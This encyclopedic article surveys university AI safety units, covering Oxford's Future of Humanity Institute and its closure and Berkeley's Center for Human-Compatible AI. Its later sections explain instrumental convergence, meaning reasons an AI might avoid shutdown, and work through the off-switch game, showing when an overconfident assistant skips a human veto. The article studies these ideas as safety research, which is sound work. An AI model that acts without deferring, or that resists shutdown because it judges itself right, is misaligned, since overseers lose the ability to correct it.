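# University units dedicated to AI safety: purposes, staffing and objections

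## What a university AI safety unit is

A university AI safety unit is a centre, institute or office inside a university whose main task is AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Some researchers reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from the most capable systems, while others include biased hiring software and chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. Under either definition, a dedicated unit has its own name, head, staff and budget. A professor who writes about AI risk between other projects does not count as a unit, nor does a committee whose members all hold other jobs.

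A recent example is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in November 2026. Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, describes it as a statewide initiative of more than 80 researchers, with a senior Columbia University administrator as interim co-director. Universities have also opened many general AI centres to promote the technology or teach people to use it, and their names can make them hard to distinguish from safety units.

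### Four purposes

Safety units do four kinds of work: research, tracking, testing of outside systems, and oversight of the university's own AI projects. One unit may do several of these.

The unit's research produces papers, software and trained people. Typical problems are how to find out what a model has learned, how to specify a goal so that a system follows its intent and not only its wording, and how people can keep the ability to correct or shut down a system that outperforms them. Engineers at AI companies, officials who draft standards and other academics use the results. The unit cannot make any of them do so, and a company may adopt a method immediately or never. The unit chooses its own questions, as far as its funders allow, and its graduates take its methods to companies and governments.

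Staff who track AI compile databases of incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did), catalogues of known risks, and regular measurements of what AI systems can do and what their makers disclose. Journalists, legislators and corporate risk managers consult these records. The staff rely largely on news reports, court filings and published papers, because a university cannot compel a company to report an accident. A rising count of incidents may therefore reflect more harm, more press attention or both.

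A unit that tests outside systems runs safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, or will do, that could cause harm. A tester might check whether a chatbot gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon, or whether a model that controls a computer stays within its permissions. The results go to the developer, to a government or to the public. For a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), they are most useful before release, when the developer can still change the system. Testers need the developer's agreement to get access that early, and the developer can refuse or may use the agreement to limit what they publish. A government can strengthen the testers' position by designating a university unit as its national AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, but the designation does not by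 itself give the unit a right to inspect anything.

Oversight of the university's own work produces approvals, conditions and refusals. Researchers need these decisions before they can proceed, and administrators need them before they buy. The university can enforce them because it employs the researchers, administers their grants and runs the network. It can, for example, withhold money until a team changes its plan. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has a mild version of this oversight. *The new thing on campus* (Kell, 2025) reports that UCLA's chief data and AI officer, Chris Mattmann, has begun an inventory of the AI tools that the campus buys and the ones that its researchers build. Mattmann also sends proposed projects through a governance process that decides which go forward and which to "turn off". Most research units have no comparable power to stop work. But the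 test Mattmann described was whether the projects' schools and deans backed them, which does not establish whether a project could hurt someone outside the university.

### Where the work sits in a university

The simplest place to do AI safety work in a university is a professor's research group. The professor wins grants, hires doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on fixed terms, and can generally start without a vote. The university seldom has to close such a group, because it ends when the professor retires, moves or stops winning grants.

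A centre inside a department gains a public name and usually some administrative help, but its director answers to a department head or dean, who often has to approve new posts and funding applications. Permanent academic appointments go through the department, where colleagues judge candidates by the standards of their own discipline. This suits a philosopher in a philosophy department much better than a research engineer, who builds and runs experiments but holds no faculty post. A department that has lost patience with a centre can also end it without a vote, by refusing to approve hires and waiting for the existing staff to leave.

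An institute that reports to the provost, the university's chief academic officer, does not depend on a single department but may need approval from higher up. According to the University of Nebraska's *Proposal to establish the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute* (2026), the bylaws require the Board of Regents, the governing body, to approve any centre that spans several departments, even if the university calls it an institute or a bureau. The university publicly launched its AI institute in February 2026, and the institute had directors for four months before the University of Nebraska Board of Regents (2026) formally approved it on 18 June.

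A unit in the provost's office does not necessarily have authority over others at the university. The trustees of Miami University, in Ohio, approved a Center for AI in September 2026 and placed it in the provost's office. According to Movers & Makers' *Miami creates new Center for AI* (2026), the centre will coordinate the university's AI initiatives and support the people who write its AI policy, but will not set that policy. At the time of the vote, it still needed a physical space.

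Institutes of this sort tend to draw their leaders from existing departments. Nebraska's co-directors are a professor of biological systems engineering and a professor of English. University College Dublin (UCD) recruited its director, Robin Burke, from outside and also appointed Burke full professor of computer science, according to the recruitment firm's notice, Perrett Laver's *Professor Robin Burke appointed as Director, UCD AI Institute* (2026). A professorship of that kind can give a director a job to fall back on if the institute closes, which an engineer on a fixed-term contract does not have.

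The remaining form is an administrative office, which belongs to the university's management. It can hire staff without an academic search, draw on central funds and write rules that bind the campus. But the president can merge or abolish it, usually without a faculty vote. Its staff rarely have tenure, which matters if their job is to object to a project the president likes. Recruitment is also difficult. The *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) found that 67 per cent of respondents had trouble hiring IT staff and only 27 per cent were raising pay in response to shortages. These figures are a rough guide at best, because just 130 of the 2,379 officers invited took part.

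### Soft money and indirect costs

Soft money is income from grants and gifts that ends on a fixed date, unlike permanent university funds. A three-year grant supports three-year contracts, but the useful period is shorter because the director spends part of the first year recruiting and the staff spend part of the last year looking for other jobs. An endowment avoids this but requires far more capital. At a payout of 4 per cent a year, $5 million yields $200,000, perhaps enough for one senior researcher with benefits. Spent over five years, the same $5 million would pay for five such researchers, but only for those five years.

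Nebraska's institute shows how a university can start an AI institute without committing permanent funds. According to the proposal to the regents, it would need no new state resources. In Silicon Prairie News' *NU System launches AI Institute to help Nebraska lead in AI research* (2026), Adrian Wisnicki, the English professor who co-directs the institute, named private foundations, government and "big tech" as other possible sources of money. He said part of the exercise was "to see who shows interest in us", though he also wanted money that fitted the institute's priorities. Support from a technology company raises few difficulties for an institute that helps farmers and hospitals adopt AI, but a unit that tests the same company's models would have to explain why anyone should trust the results.

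Indirect costs are the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings, administration and services. In the United States, a university negotiates a rate with the federal government and applies it to most of the direct costs of a federal grant, such as salaries and travel. If the rate is 50 per cent and a project has $1 million in direct costs, all eligible, the grant comes to $1.5 million, of which the university keeps a third. Private foundations often pay much less. If a foundation allows 10 per cent, the same project brings in $1.1 million, and the university has to find the other $400,000 elsewhere or provide less space and support. A safety centre funded mainly by philanthropy can therefore have ample money for its own work and still strain the university's budget.

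### The programmes next door

Most of the AI activity around a safety unit belongs to innovation or literacy programmes. Innovation programmes develop AI, apply it in research and bring it to market. Literacy programmes teach students, staff or the public to understand and use it. Many universities combine the two under one head.

The University of Minnesota did so in March 2026 with its AI Hub. The launch announcement lists six tasks: partnerships with industry and policymakers, promotion of discoveries in fields such as agriculture and medicine, teaching for the university's students and staff, support for schools, retraining for working professionals, and an "ethical and responsible framework" to guide governance and AI fluency. The word "safety" appears in neither the announcement nor the provost's letter to the campus, *Advancing our roadmap with launch of AI Hub*, although the letter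 does make the hub's head, the new vice provost for AI, responsible for expanding AI governance as well as literacy. Both documents are publicity for a launch, so they are better evidence of the hub's priorities than of what it will do.

The University of Nebraska's proposal to its regents for an AI institute describes a hub for "responsible, safe, and human-centered" AI that will help communities use AI "safely and effectively". The institute's main tasks are research, teaching and public engagement across four campuses, in fields from food systems to national security. *University of Nebraska launches AI Institute to lead in ethical innovation* (Elnes, 2026) quotes Wisnicki on threats from AI to the environment, society and students' intellectual development. The institute's leaders are aware of harm, but the proposal does not task the institute with testing models or recording incidents.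 Google was among the institute's first supporters.

UCD's AI Institute, which opened in October 2026, comes closer to safety research. Its core is an AI Design Studio, a team of engineers who will adapt or build AI tools for researchers in medicine, climate science, the humanities and other fields, with help from specialists in ethics and compliance. TechCentral.ie reports that the institute will also evaluate AI's effects on society and inform regulation in Ireland and the European Union. Burke, whose field includes fairness in recommender systems, said an independent academic institution has a responsibility to examine AI's capabilities and limitations critically. If the institute hires people solely to do that, it will have something like a safety research group, separate from the engineers who help other researchers use AI.

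The University of Toronto began with a temporary AI Task Force, which ran six working groups from May 2024 to June 2025. The task force assumed that people would adopt AI anyway. Its head, Susan McCahan, said in the university's *Becoming 'AI-ready'* that AI was "coming in through our windows and doors". The task force acknowledged bias, misuse, environmental damage and decisions that nobody can explain. It recommended training, technical response teams, an advisory group called the AI Adoption Table, and an "AI Kitchen", a secure computing environment where staff and students can try out AI projects. According to the university's *Governance and Strategy*, users of the kitchen will be able to compare tools on technical, ethical and environmental criteria once it has matured. This would be a form of testing, but of tools the campus may want to use. The Adoption Table has 18 members, including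 a lawyer, a librarian and the chief information officer. It can advise, but its 2026–27 calendar shows five one-hour meetings, with more if needed, which is too little time to investigate anything.

Chief AI officers are the newest university posts related to AI safety units. UCLA appointed Mattmann in 2024, and the University of Utah and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County followed in 2025. In June 2026 the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill chose a nursing professor (Taylor, 2026, *UNC Announces Saif Kharait As New Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*). Their duties vary. Amarda Shehu of George Mason University wants every graduate to have some AI literacy. At Utah, Manish Parashar works closely with Microsoft and OpenAI, and his office writes rules on "what data can be used with which tool" (IT Brew, *Why the University of Utah decided to hire a CAIO*). David Ebert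 of the University of Arizona leads 49 faculty and staff members who are drafting a plan for AI use that they will revise every semester (Arizona Daily Star, *U of A official*). Individual colleges also have AI literacy posts. Penn State's College of Education created a two-year post in August 2026, which Koons (2026) presents as a link between teachers and college leaders in *College of Education names faculty director for AI literacy and innovation*.

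For these officers, safety mostly means safe use: which data may enter a chatbot, which tools the university has approved, and what students should know before they rely on an answer. This work is necessary, and many campuses still need to improve at it. In Flaherty and Custer's small survey, only 31 per cent of technology chiefs reported strong data governance for AI, while 49 per cent ranked generative AI as a high or essential priority. A university could do all of this work well and still have nobody studying whether the next frontier model is dangerous.

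### Chronology, 2005 to 2026

- **2005:** The University of Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects, AI among them.
- **2016:** Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.
- **2017:** A group based at Stanford University published the first AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field.
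- **2019:** Facebook agreed to fund an Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, an early case of company support for a neighbouring kind of unit.
- **2020:** Stanford began to ask some applicants for internal AI grants to address risks to society before they received the money.
- **April 2024:** Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **May 2024:** Singapore designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its national AI safety institute.
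- **August 2024:** Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from earlier studies.
- **November 2026:** New York State announced its centre at Binghamton University.

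## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its closure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with enough money for three years. It lasted almost nineteen, grew to about 40 staff and closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it.

Most of the published detail about the closure comes from people who worked at the institute. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there for 18 years, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. For *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff and a few outsiders, some of them critical. The university answered his detailed questions with the short statement it had already released. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to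 comment.

### Origins and purpose

James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it provided FHI's first funding. Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, which became the institute's administrative home. FHI also belonged to the interdisciplinary school that Martin had funded, now the Oxford Martin School, and shared offices with a centre for practical ethics.

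On its first website, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Bostrom recruited people from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics who could work on questions that had no established method, and did not ask them to teach. At first he could afford only three. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, concerned the ethics of enhancing human memory and thinking. Sandberg recalls that the shortage of money pushed them into less relevant topics, and that outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels and limited some of the institute's choices.

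AI became one of the institute's main subjects partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the danger that people will lose control of machines far more capable than themselves. While he was writing it, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a second team, on AI governance, the study of how rules and institutions can shape AI's development and use.

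### Funders and growth

The final report lists these main sources of money:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
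| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Some of the earlier funding came with conditions. Amlin, for example, wanted research on whether many insurers could fail at once because they relied on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg considers the research useful but not a natural fit for the institute. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave far more and let the researchers choose their subjects, but its funding made FHI heavily dependent on one donor. Its 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private individuals had together provided up to 2016. The donation behind it was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

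The institute expanded quickly. It set up a team on biological risks, offered scholarships to Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology, and in 2018 opened a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to decide what to work on. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

FHI offered its recruits contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends the practice, arguing that because the university could hardly dismiss anyone, short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. The short contracts also made the institute easy to close.

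The institute hired fewer researchers than its large 2018 grant could have funded. Much of the money remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and, later, to its hiring freeze.

### Work on AI safety and governance

The institute's best-known contribution to AI safety is a pair of arguments in Bostrom's 2012 paper, *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with quite different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with nearly any goal. If the two theses are right, designers have to build in safe behaviour deliberately, because greater intelligence will not produce it. The few people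 working on the problem were already discussing similar ideas, and Sandberg credits FHI with formalising them.

Others at the institute looked for ways to make systems safe. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether people could safely use an isolated AI that could only answer questions. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau worked on how to let people interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist interruption. Owain Evans and his colleagues studied how a system could infer people's values from their behaviour, and later how developers might build AI that does not lie. FHI's researchers also began publishing at mainstream AI conferences, partly because many practitioners doubted that there was any science in AI safety.

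The governance research addressed a different problem, which was that a company or government might know how to build a safe system and still not do it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a winner-takes-all race in which developers can move faster by skipping precautions, and the prize can lead all of them to rush. In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda for the field, Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities, and a workshop at the institute led to a widely read report on how people might use AI maliciously. Cullen O'Keefe and others later proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits with humanity.

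FHI also pioneered surveys of AI researchers. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw a non-trivial chance of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. The final report treats such forecasts cautiously, because experts disagree widely and have a poor record of predicting progress in their own fields.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of the institute's output was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She thought it divided existential risk into separate topics such as AI and biology when it should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of these risks. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, praised the depth of FHI's research. He thought its picture of a single AI taking over the world was outdated, but said the technology might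 make it relevant again. Eric Drexler, who was himself at FHI, also challenged this picture, arguing in 2019 that many uses of advanced AI do not require an agent with goals.

### The freeze and the closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, attributes it to the university rather than the faculty, and adds that negotiation briefly lifted it from time to time.

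The freeze caused most of the institute's decline well before its formal closure. Lead researchers and many junior ones left, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. When Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, left that month, the faculty lent the institute a replacement who covered a fraction of her hours. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

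*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a November 2024 article by Ough, reports that senior staff considered several alternatives before the institute closed. These were handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. Many were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough presents this only as a suspicion. The article also reports that Bostrom regretted not having "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

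Oxford said in a three-sentence statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. It recognised the institute's "important contribution" to the field, in which it said other Oxford researchers are likely to continue working. The statement does not explain the freeze, name the body that made the final decision or say what was wrong with the existing structure. Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

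The two sides' accounts overlap, since a faculty with too few administrators would process grants slowly and might also conclude that it could not run an institute of 40 people. They disagree about the faculty's motive. Former staff told Ough they believed the faculty meant the restrictions to stifle their work, whereas the university presents the closure as the result of an ordinary review. Without the faculty's records from 2020, an outsider cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling to support the institute.

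### Where the people and projects went

The largest departure came in 2021, when Dafoe's governance team, by then the institute's largest, became an independent non-profit called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI gave a more specific reason in its announcement at the time: Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, and the university told the team that he could not hold both appointments.

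Such a refusal can be more than bureaucratic, since a university might reasonably hesitate to let an employee of an AI company direct a group that studies how to govern AI companies. Outside Oxford, Dafoe could keep a formal connection to the group. Garfinkel, who took over as acting director, reported that Dafoe became president and joined a new advisory board. When GovAI relaunched, it kept most of its research programme and said the greater flexibility of a non-profit would let it do more to develop the field, for instance by bringing in and training new researchers.

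Dozens of other former staff went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback after he left. This method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and every major chatbot developer has used it. FHI deserves some credit for his career, but not for the method. He went on to lead safety teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined a research centre in Stockholm. By 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, was at Forethought, a non-profit based in Oxford but not affiliated with the university.

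### How far bureaucracy explains the outcome

Many former FHI staff believe that university administration is too slow and rigid for research on a fast-moving technology. They have good evidence that Oxford was slow. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The count became a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford". But it covers only one grant, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for other Oxford institutes, so we can't tell from it whether FHI's experience was unusually bad.

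During the first wave of Covid-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that advised officials in several countries. He wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to use it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. A unit that tests AI systems would need similar engineers, often at equally short notice.

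The hiring rules were also a lasting obstacle. According to Sandberg, the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and the emphasis on conventional academic credentials excluded some candidates from under-represented groups. These restrictions hinder an AI safety unit more than most research groups, because a single project may need a philosopher, a machine-learning engineer and a lawyer.

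But the institute also made its own position worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became founding executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when the university required Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty with the monthly bill. Each lapse was trivial, but the faculty's administrators had to deal with all of them. Bostrom also spent little time on relations with the philosophers. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university reacted badly.

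Some of the sharpest criticism came from the institute's own staff. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but said it set the institute back by about a year once it reached the faculty. Sandberg concedes much of the criticism, writing that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one.

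The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022 damaged effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. FHI shared funders, people and, from 2021, a building with the movement. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him, then concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Both scandals came too late to explain the freeze that began in 2020. Either could have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute in 2023, although Bostrom says the university told him the email had played no part.

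The institute also fit poorly in a philosophy faculty, regardless of anyone's conduct. Ough reports that it outgrew the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The faculty would have had to spend scarce administrative time on work it did not rate highly. A computer science department or an institute under the provost might have judged the same research differently, though contracts could have been slow there too.

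The Global Priorities Institute also studied large questions about the future and belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and it was still open when Ough published his article seven months after FHI closed. He describes it as "less zany" and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. The faculty's rules therefore did not make such an institute impossible, at least for a time. This is evidence against the claim that universities cannot house work of this kind, but it is consistent with the narrower complaint that they tolerate such work only when it resembles ordinary academic research.

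FHI also owed a good deal to Oxford. Martin's gift to the university paid for its start, the doctoral scholarships drew on Oxford's own students, and the university's name helped politicians and scientists take strange-sounding subjects seriously. For years, when most academics thought superintelligent machines were an eccentric subject, FHI's researchers could study them without having to show that the subject had a market or a political sponsor. GovAI built its reputation and staff at Oxford in its first years, before it succeeded as a non-profit, so its later success does not prove that it could have begun as one.

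FHI's closure shows that money and fame are not enough when the host controls appointments. FHI had the largest donation in its faculty's history but could not use it to hire staff. A donor to a new unit could reduce the risk of this happening again by asking, before the first payment, for written terms on who approves hires, how long approval may take and whether the unit can move to another department with its funds. Because the closure had many plausible causes, it cannot establish that university bureaucracy defeats AI safety research in general.

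Ough reports that within four months of the closure, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff, a greater emphasis on classical philosophy and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI. The closure therefore does not show that Oxford's philosophers objected to the subject.

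## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, depends heavily on one professor, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced a launch grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, which began funding Oxford's FHI a year later. CHAI's senior researchers were already professors in computer science and psychology departments, so CHAI, unlike FHI, did not need a faculty to create posts for them.

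In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) says the centre aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". He thinks designers should be able to prove that a system will work across a wide range of situations, including ones they did not expect, and that it is not enough for the system to seem to work.

Russell blames much of the danger on what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a person sets a goal, such as winning a chess game, and the machine works out how to achieve it. He discussed this in October 2026 in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a fuller account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said the model worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than drive to the lift. A machine with wider powers can do great damage if someone words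 its goal slightly wrong, which Russell compares to King Midas's wish. He thinks perfect alignment with human wishes is unattainable and regrets having used the term "value alignment" in 2014. He proposes instead a machine that stays unsure what people want and keeps learning it from them.

### People and organisation

Russell started the centre with seven collaborators: three at Berkeley, two at Cornell University and two at the University of Michigan. Princeton University now appears on the faculty list too, because one of the seven, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, moved there. In September 2026 CHAI's *Our People* listed 60 people in these groups:

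| Group | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 10 | Professors at the four universities |
| Operations staff | 3 | Executive director, assistant director and Russell's assistant |
| Researchers | 6 | Three scientists, a research engineer and two research associates |
| Research fellows | 7 | Mostly postdoctoral researchers |
| Graduate students | 21 | 20 doctoral students and one master's student |
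| Interns | 13 | Students and career-changers on short projects |

The real number is probably lower, because some entries are years out of date. One professor's biography still describes a move planned for July 2018. The ten professors listed also have their own laboratories and students, so they do not amount to ten full-time salaries.

Russell is the faculty director. Mark Nitzberg, who has built companies in computer vision and other fields, is the executive director and also handles outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab, which CHAI is part of. Russell advises at least 12 of the 21 graduate students and works with at least five of the seven research fellows, according to their biographies. If Russell left, the other professors could keep their own groups going, but someone would have to take over his work with most of CHAI's graduate students and research fellows.

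The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside non-profit, employs one of CHAI's three operations staff, Russell's assistant. This arrangement, which FHI would have found useful, lets a donor-funded organisation provide administrative help without a university appointment. CHAI still hires researchers through Berkeley in the ordinary way. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a full-time, one-year post at CHAI.

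### The off-switch game

If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, most capable machines would have a reason to avoid shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at CHAI, and his advisers described conditions under which a machine would instead have an incentive to allow it.

The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to let it proceed. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

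Suppose a software assistant is deciding whether to cancel someone's afternoon meeting. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the person would welcome this, in which case they gain 10 points. Otherwise the meeting matters, and they lose 10 points if it is cancelled. The person knows which is true.

| Assistant's choice | Cancelling helps (60%) | Cancelling hurts (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
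| Cancel immediately | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant waits, the person approves the cancellation when it helps and switches the assistant off when it would hurt, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The 4-point difference is the expected harm that the person's veto prevents.

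The same reasoning applies to any action whose value is uncertain. Acting yields the average of all the possible outcomes, good and bad. Waiting lets the person block the bad outcomes, so each of them counts as zero and the average cannot be lower, provided that the person always chooses correctly and the delay does no harm. The assistant therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a separate rule about obedience.

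### When the result fails

The assistant has no incentive to wait if it is certain that cancelling helps. Acting and waiting are then both worth 10, so any loss from waiting makes acting the better choice. An uncertain assistant can also have reason to act without asking, as it would in the example if the delay left the person more than 4 points worse off.

Human error also affects whether the assistant should wait. If the person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, whichever choice is right, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than the 2 from acting. But if the assistant is 95 per cent confident that cancelling helps, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it acts without waiting for the person. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a confident assistant defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects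 to be.

This would be sensible if the assistant's confidence were always justified, but training might leave it 95 per cent confident when the true chance is 60 per cent. It would then ignore the same slightly unreliable person and act, for an expected 2 points, when waiting would have been worth 5. The result therefore depends on how well the assistant's confidence matches the facts, and the game includes no method for achieving that.

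Later work removed some of the original paper's simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises its assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors as unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine the choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats what the person tells the robot about their preferences as part of the game. It notes the same weakness, that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

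This also assumes that the robot's only aim is the person's benefit. If a company trains an assistant to maximise the time people spend with it, the assistant gains nothing from a veto that shortens the session. The game also has only one person, while in practice there may be many with conflicting wishes. Russell told the Estonian outlet ERR Novaator, in *TI pioneer*, that an assistant should consider the interests of all humanity, not just its user's. That makes the assistant's uncertainty much harder to specify.

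An incentive to accept shutdown helps only if the off switch works. In the same interview, Russell called a universal off switch for AI agents technically difficult but essential, because unplugging a machine does not stop software that can copy itself. He wants a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not disable.

There is also a gap between the theory and current products. Russell pointed out in a 2023 report that nobody designs a large language model in the traditional sense, and that a trained network does its task according to unknown principles. Engineers cannot simply look up how uncertain it is about a user's wishes and adjust the number. Some people at CHAI are working on this gap, including Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student looking for methods to solve such games at a larger scale, and an intern measuring how well language-model agents hand over control to avoid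 failure.

### What graduates went on to do

CHAI's alumni list gives jobs for 15 people who came to the centre as doctoral students. Five work at AI safety non-profits, including Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Another five are at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Three are professors, at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two are at other companies. The list leaves out some alumni, such as Andrea Bajcsy, whom the 2023 report names as a new professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

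First jobs do not always predict later careers. CHAI (2020) announced that Hadfield-Menell was going to MIT and Rohin Shah to DeepMind, and both are still listed there. CHAI (2021) reported that Thomas Krendl Gilbert had taken a postdoctoral post at Cornell Tech and Vael Gates one at Stanford. Gilbert now runs a company, and Gates works at FAR AI.

Many of these people might have worked on safety anyway, since students who already cared about it had good reason to apply to CHAI. Shah's case is better evidence that the centre made a difference. He began his doctorate working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after he became convinced that safe AI was important. He then went to DeepMind's technical safety team.

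### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy, which Longterm Wiki reports has renamed itself Coefficient Giving, made three grants to CHAI:

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | Research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Renewal, with more research and student training |

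The launch figures come from Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*. The foundation Good Ventures gives the dates of the other two awards in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The three awards total $17,710,796. The renewal figure includes a revision Open Philanthropy made in April 2024.

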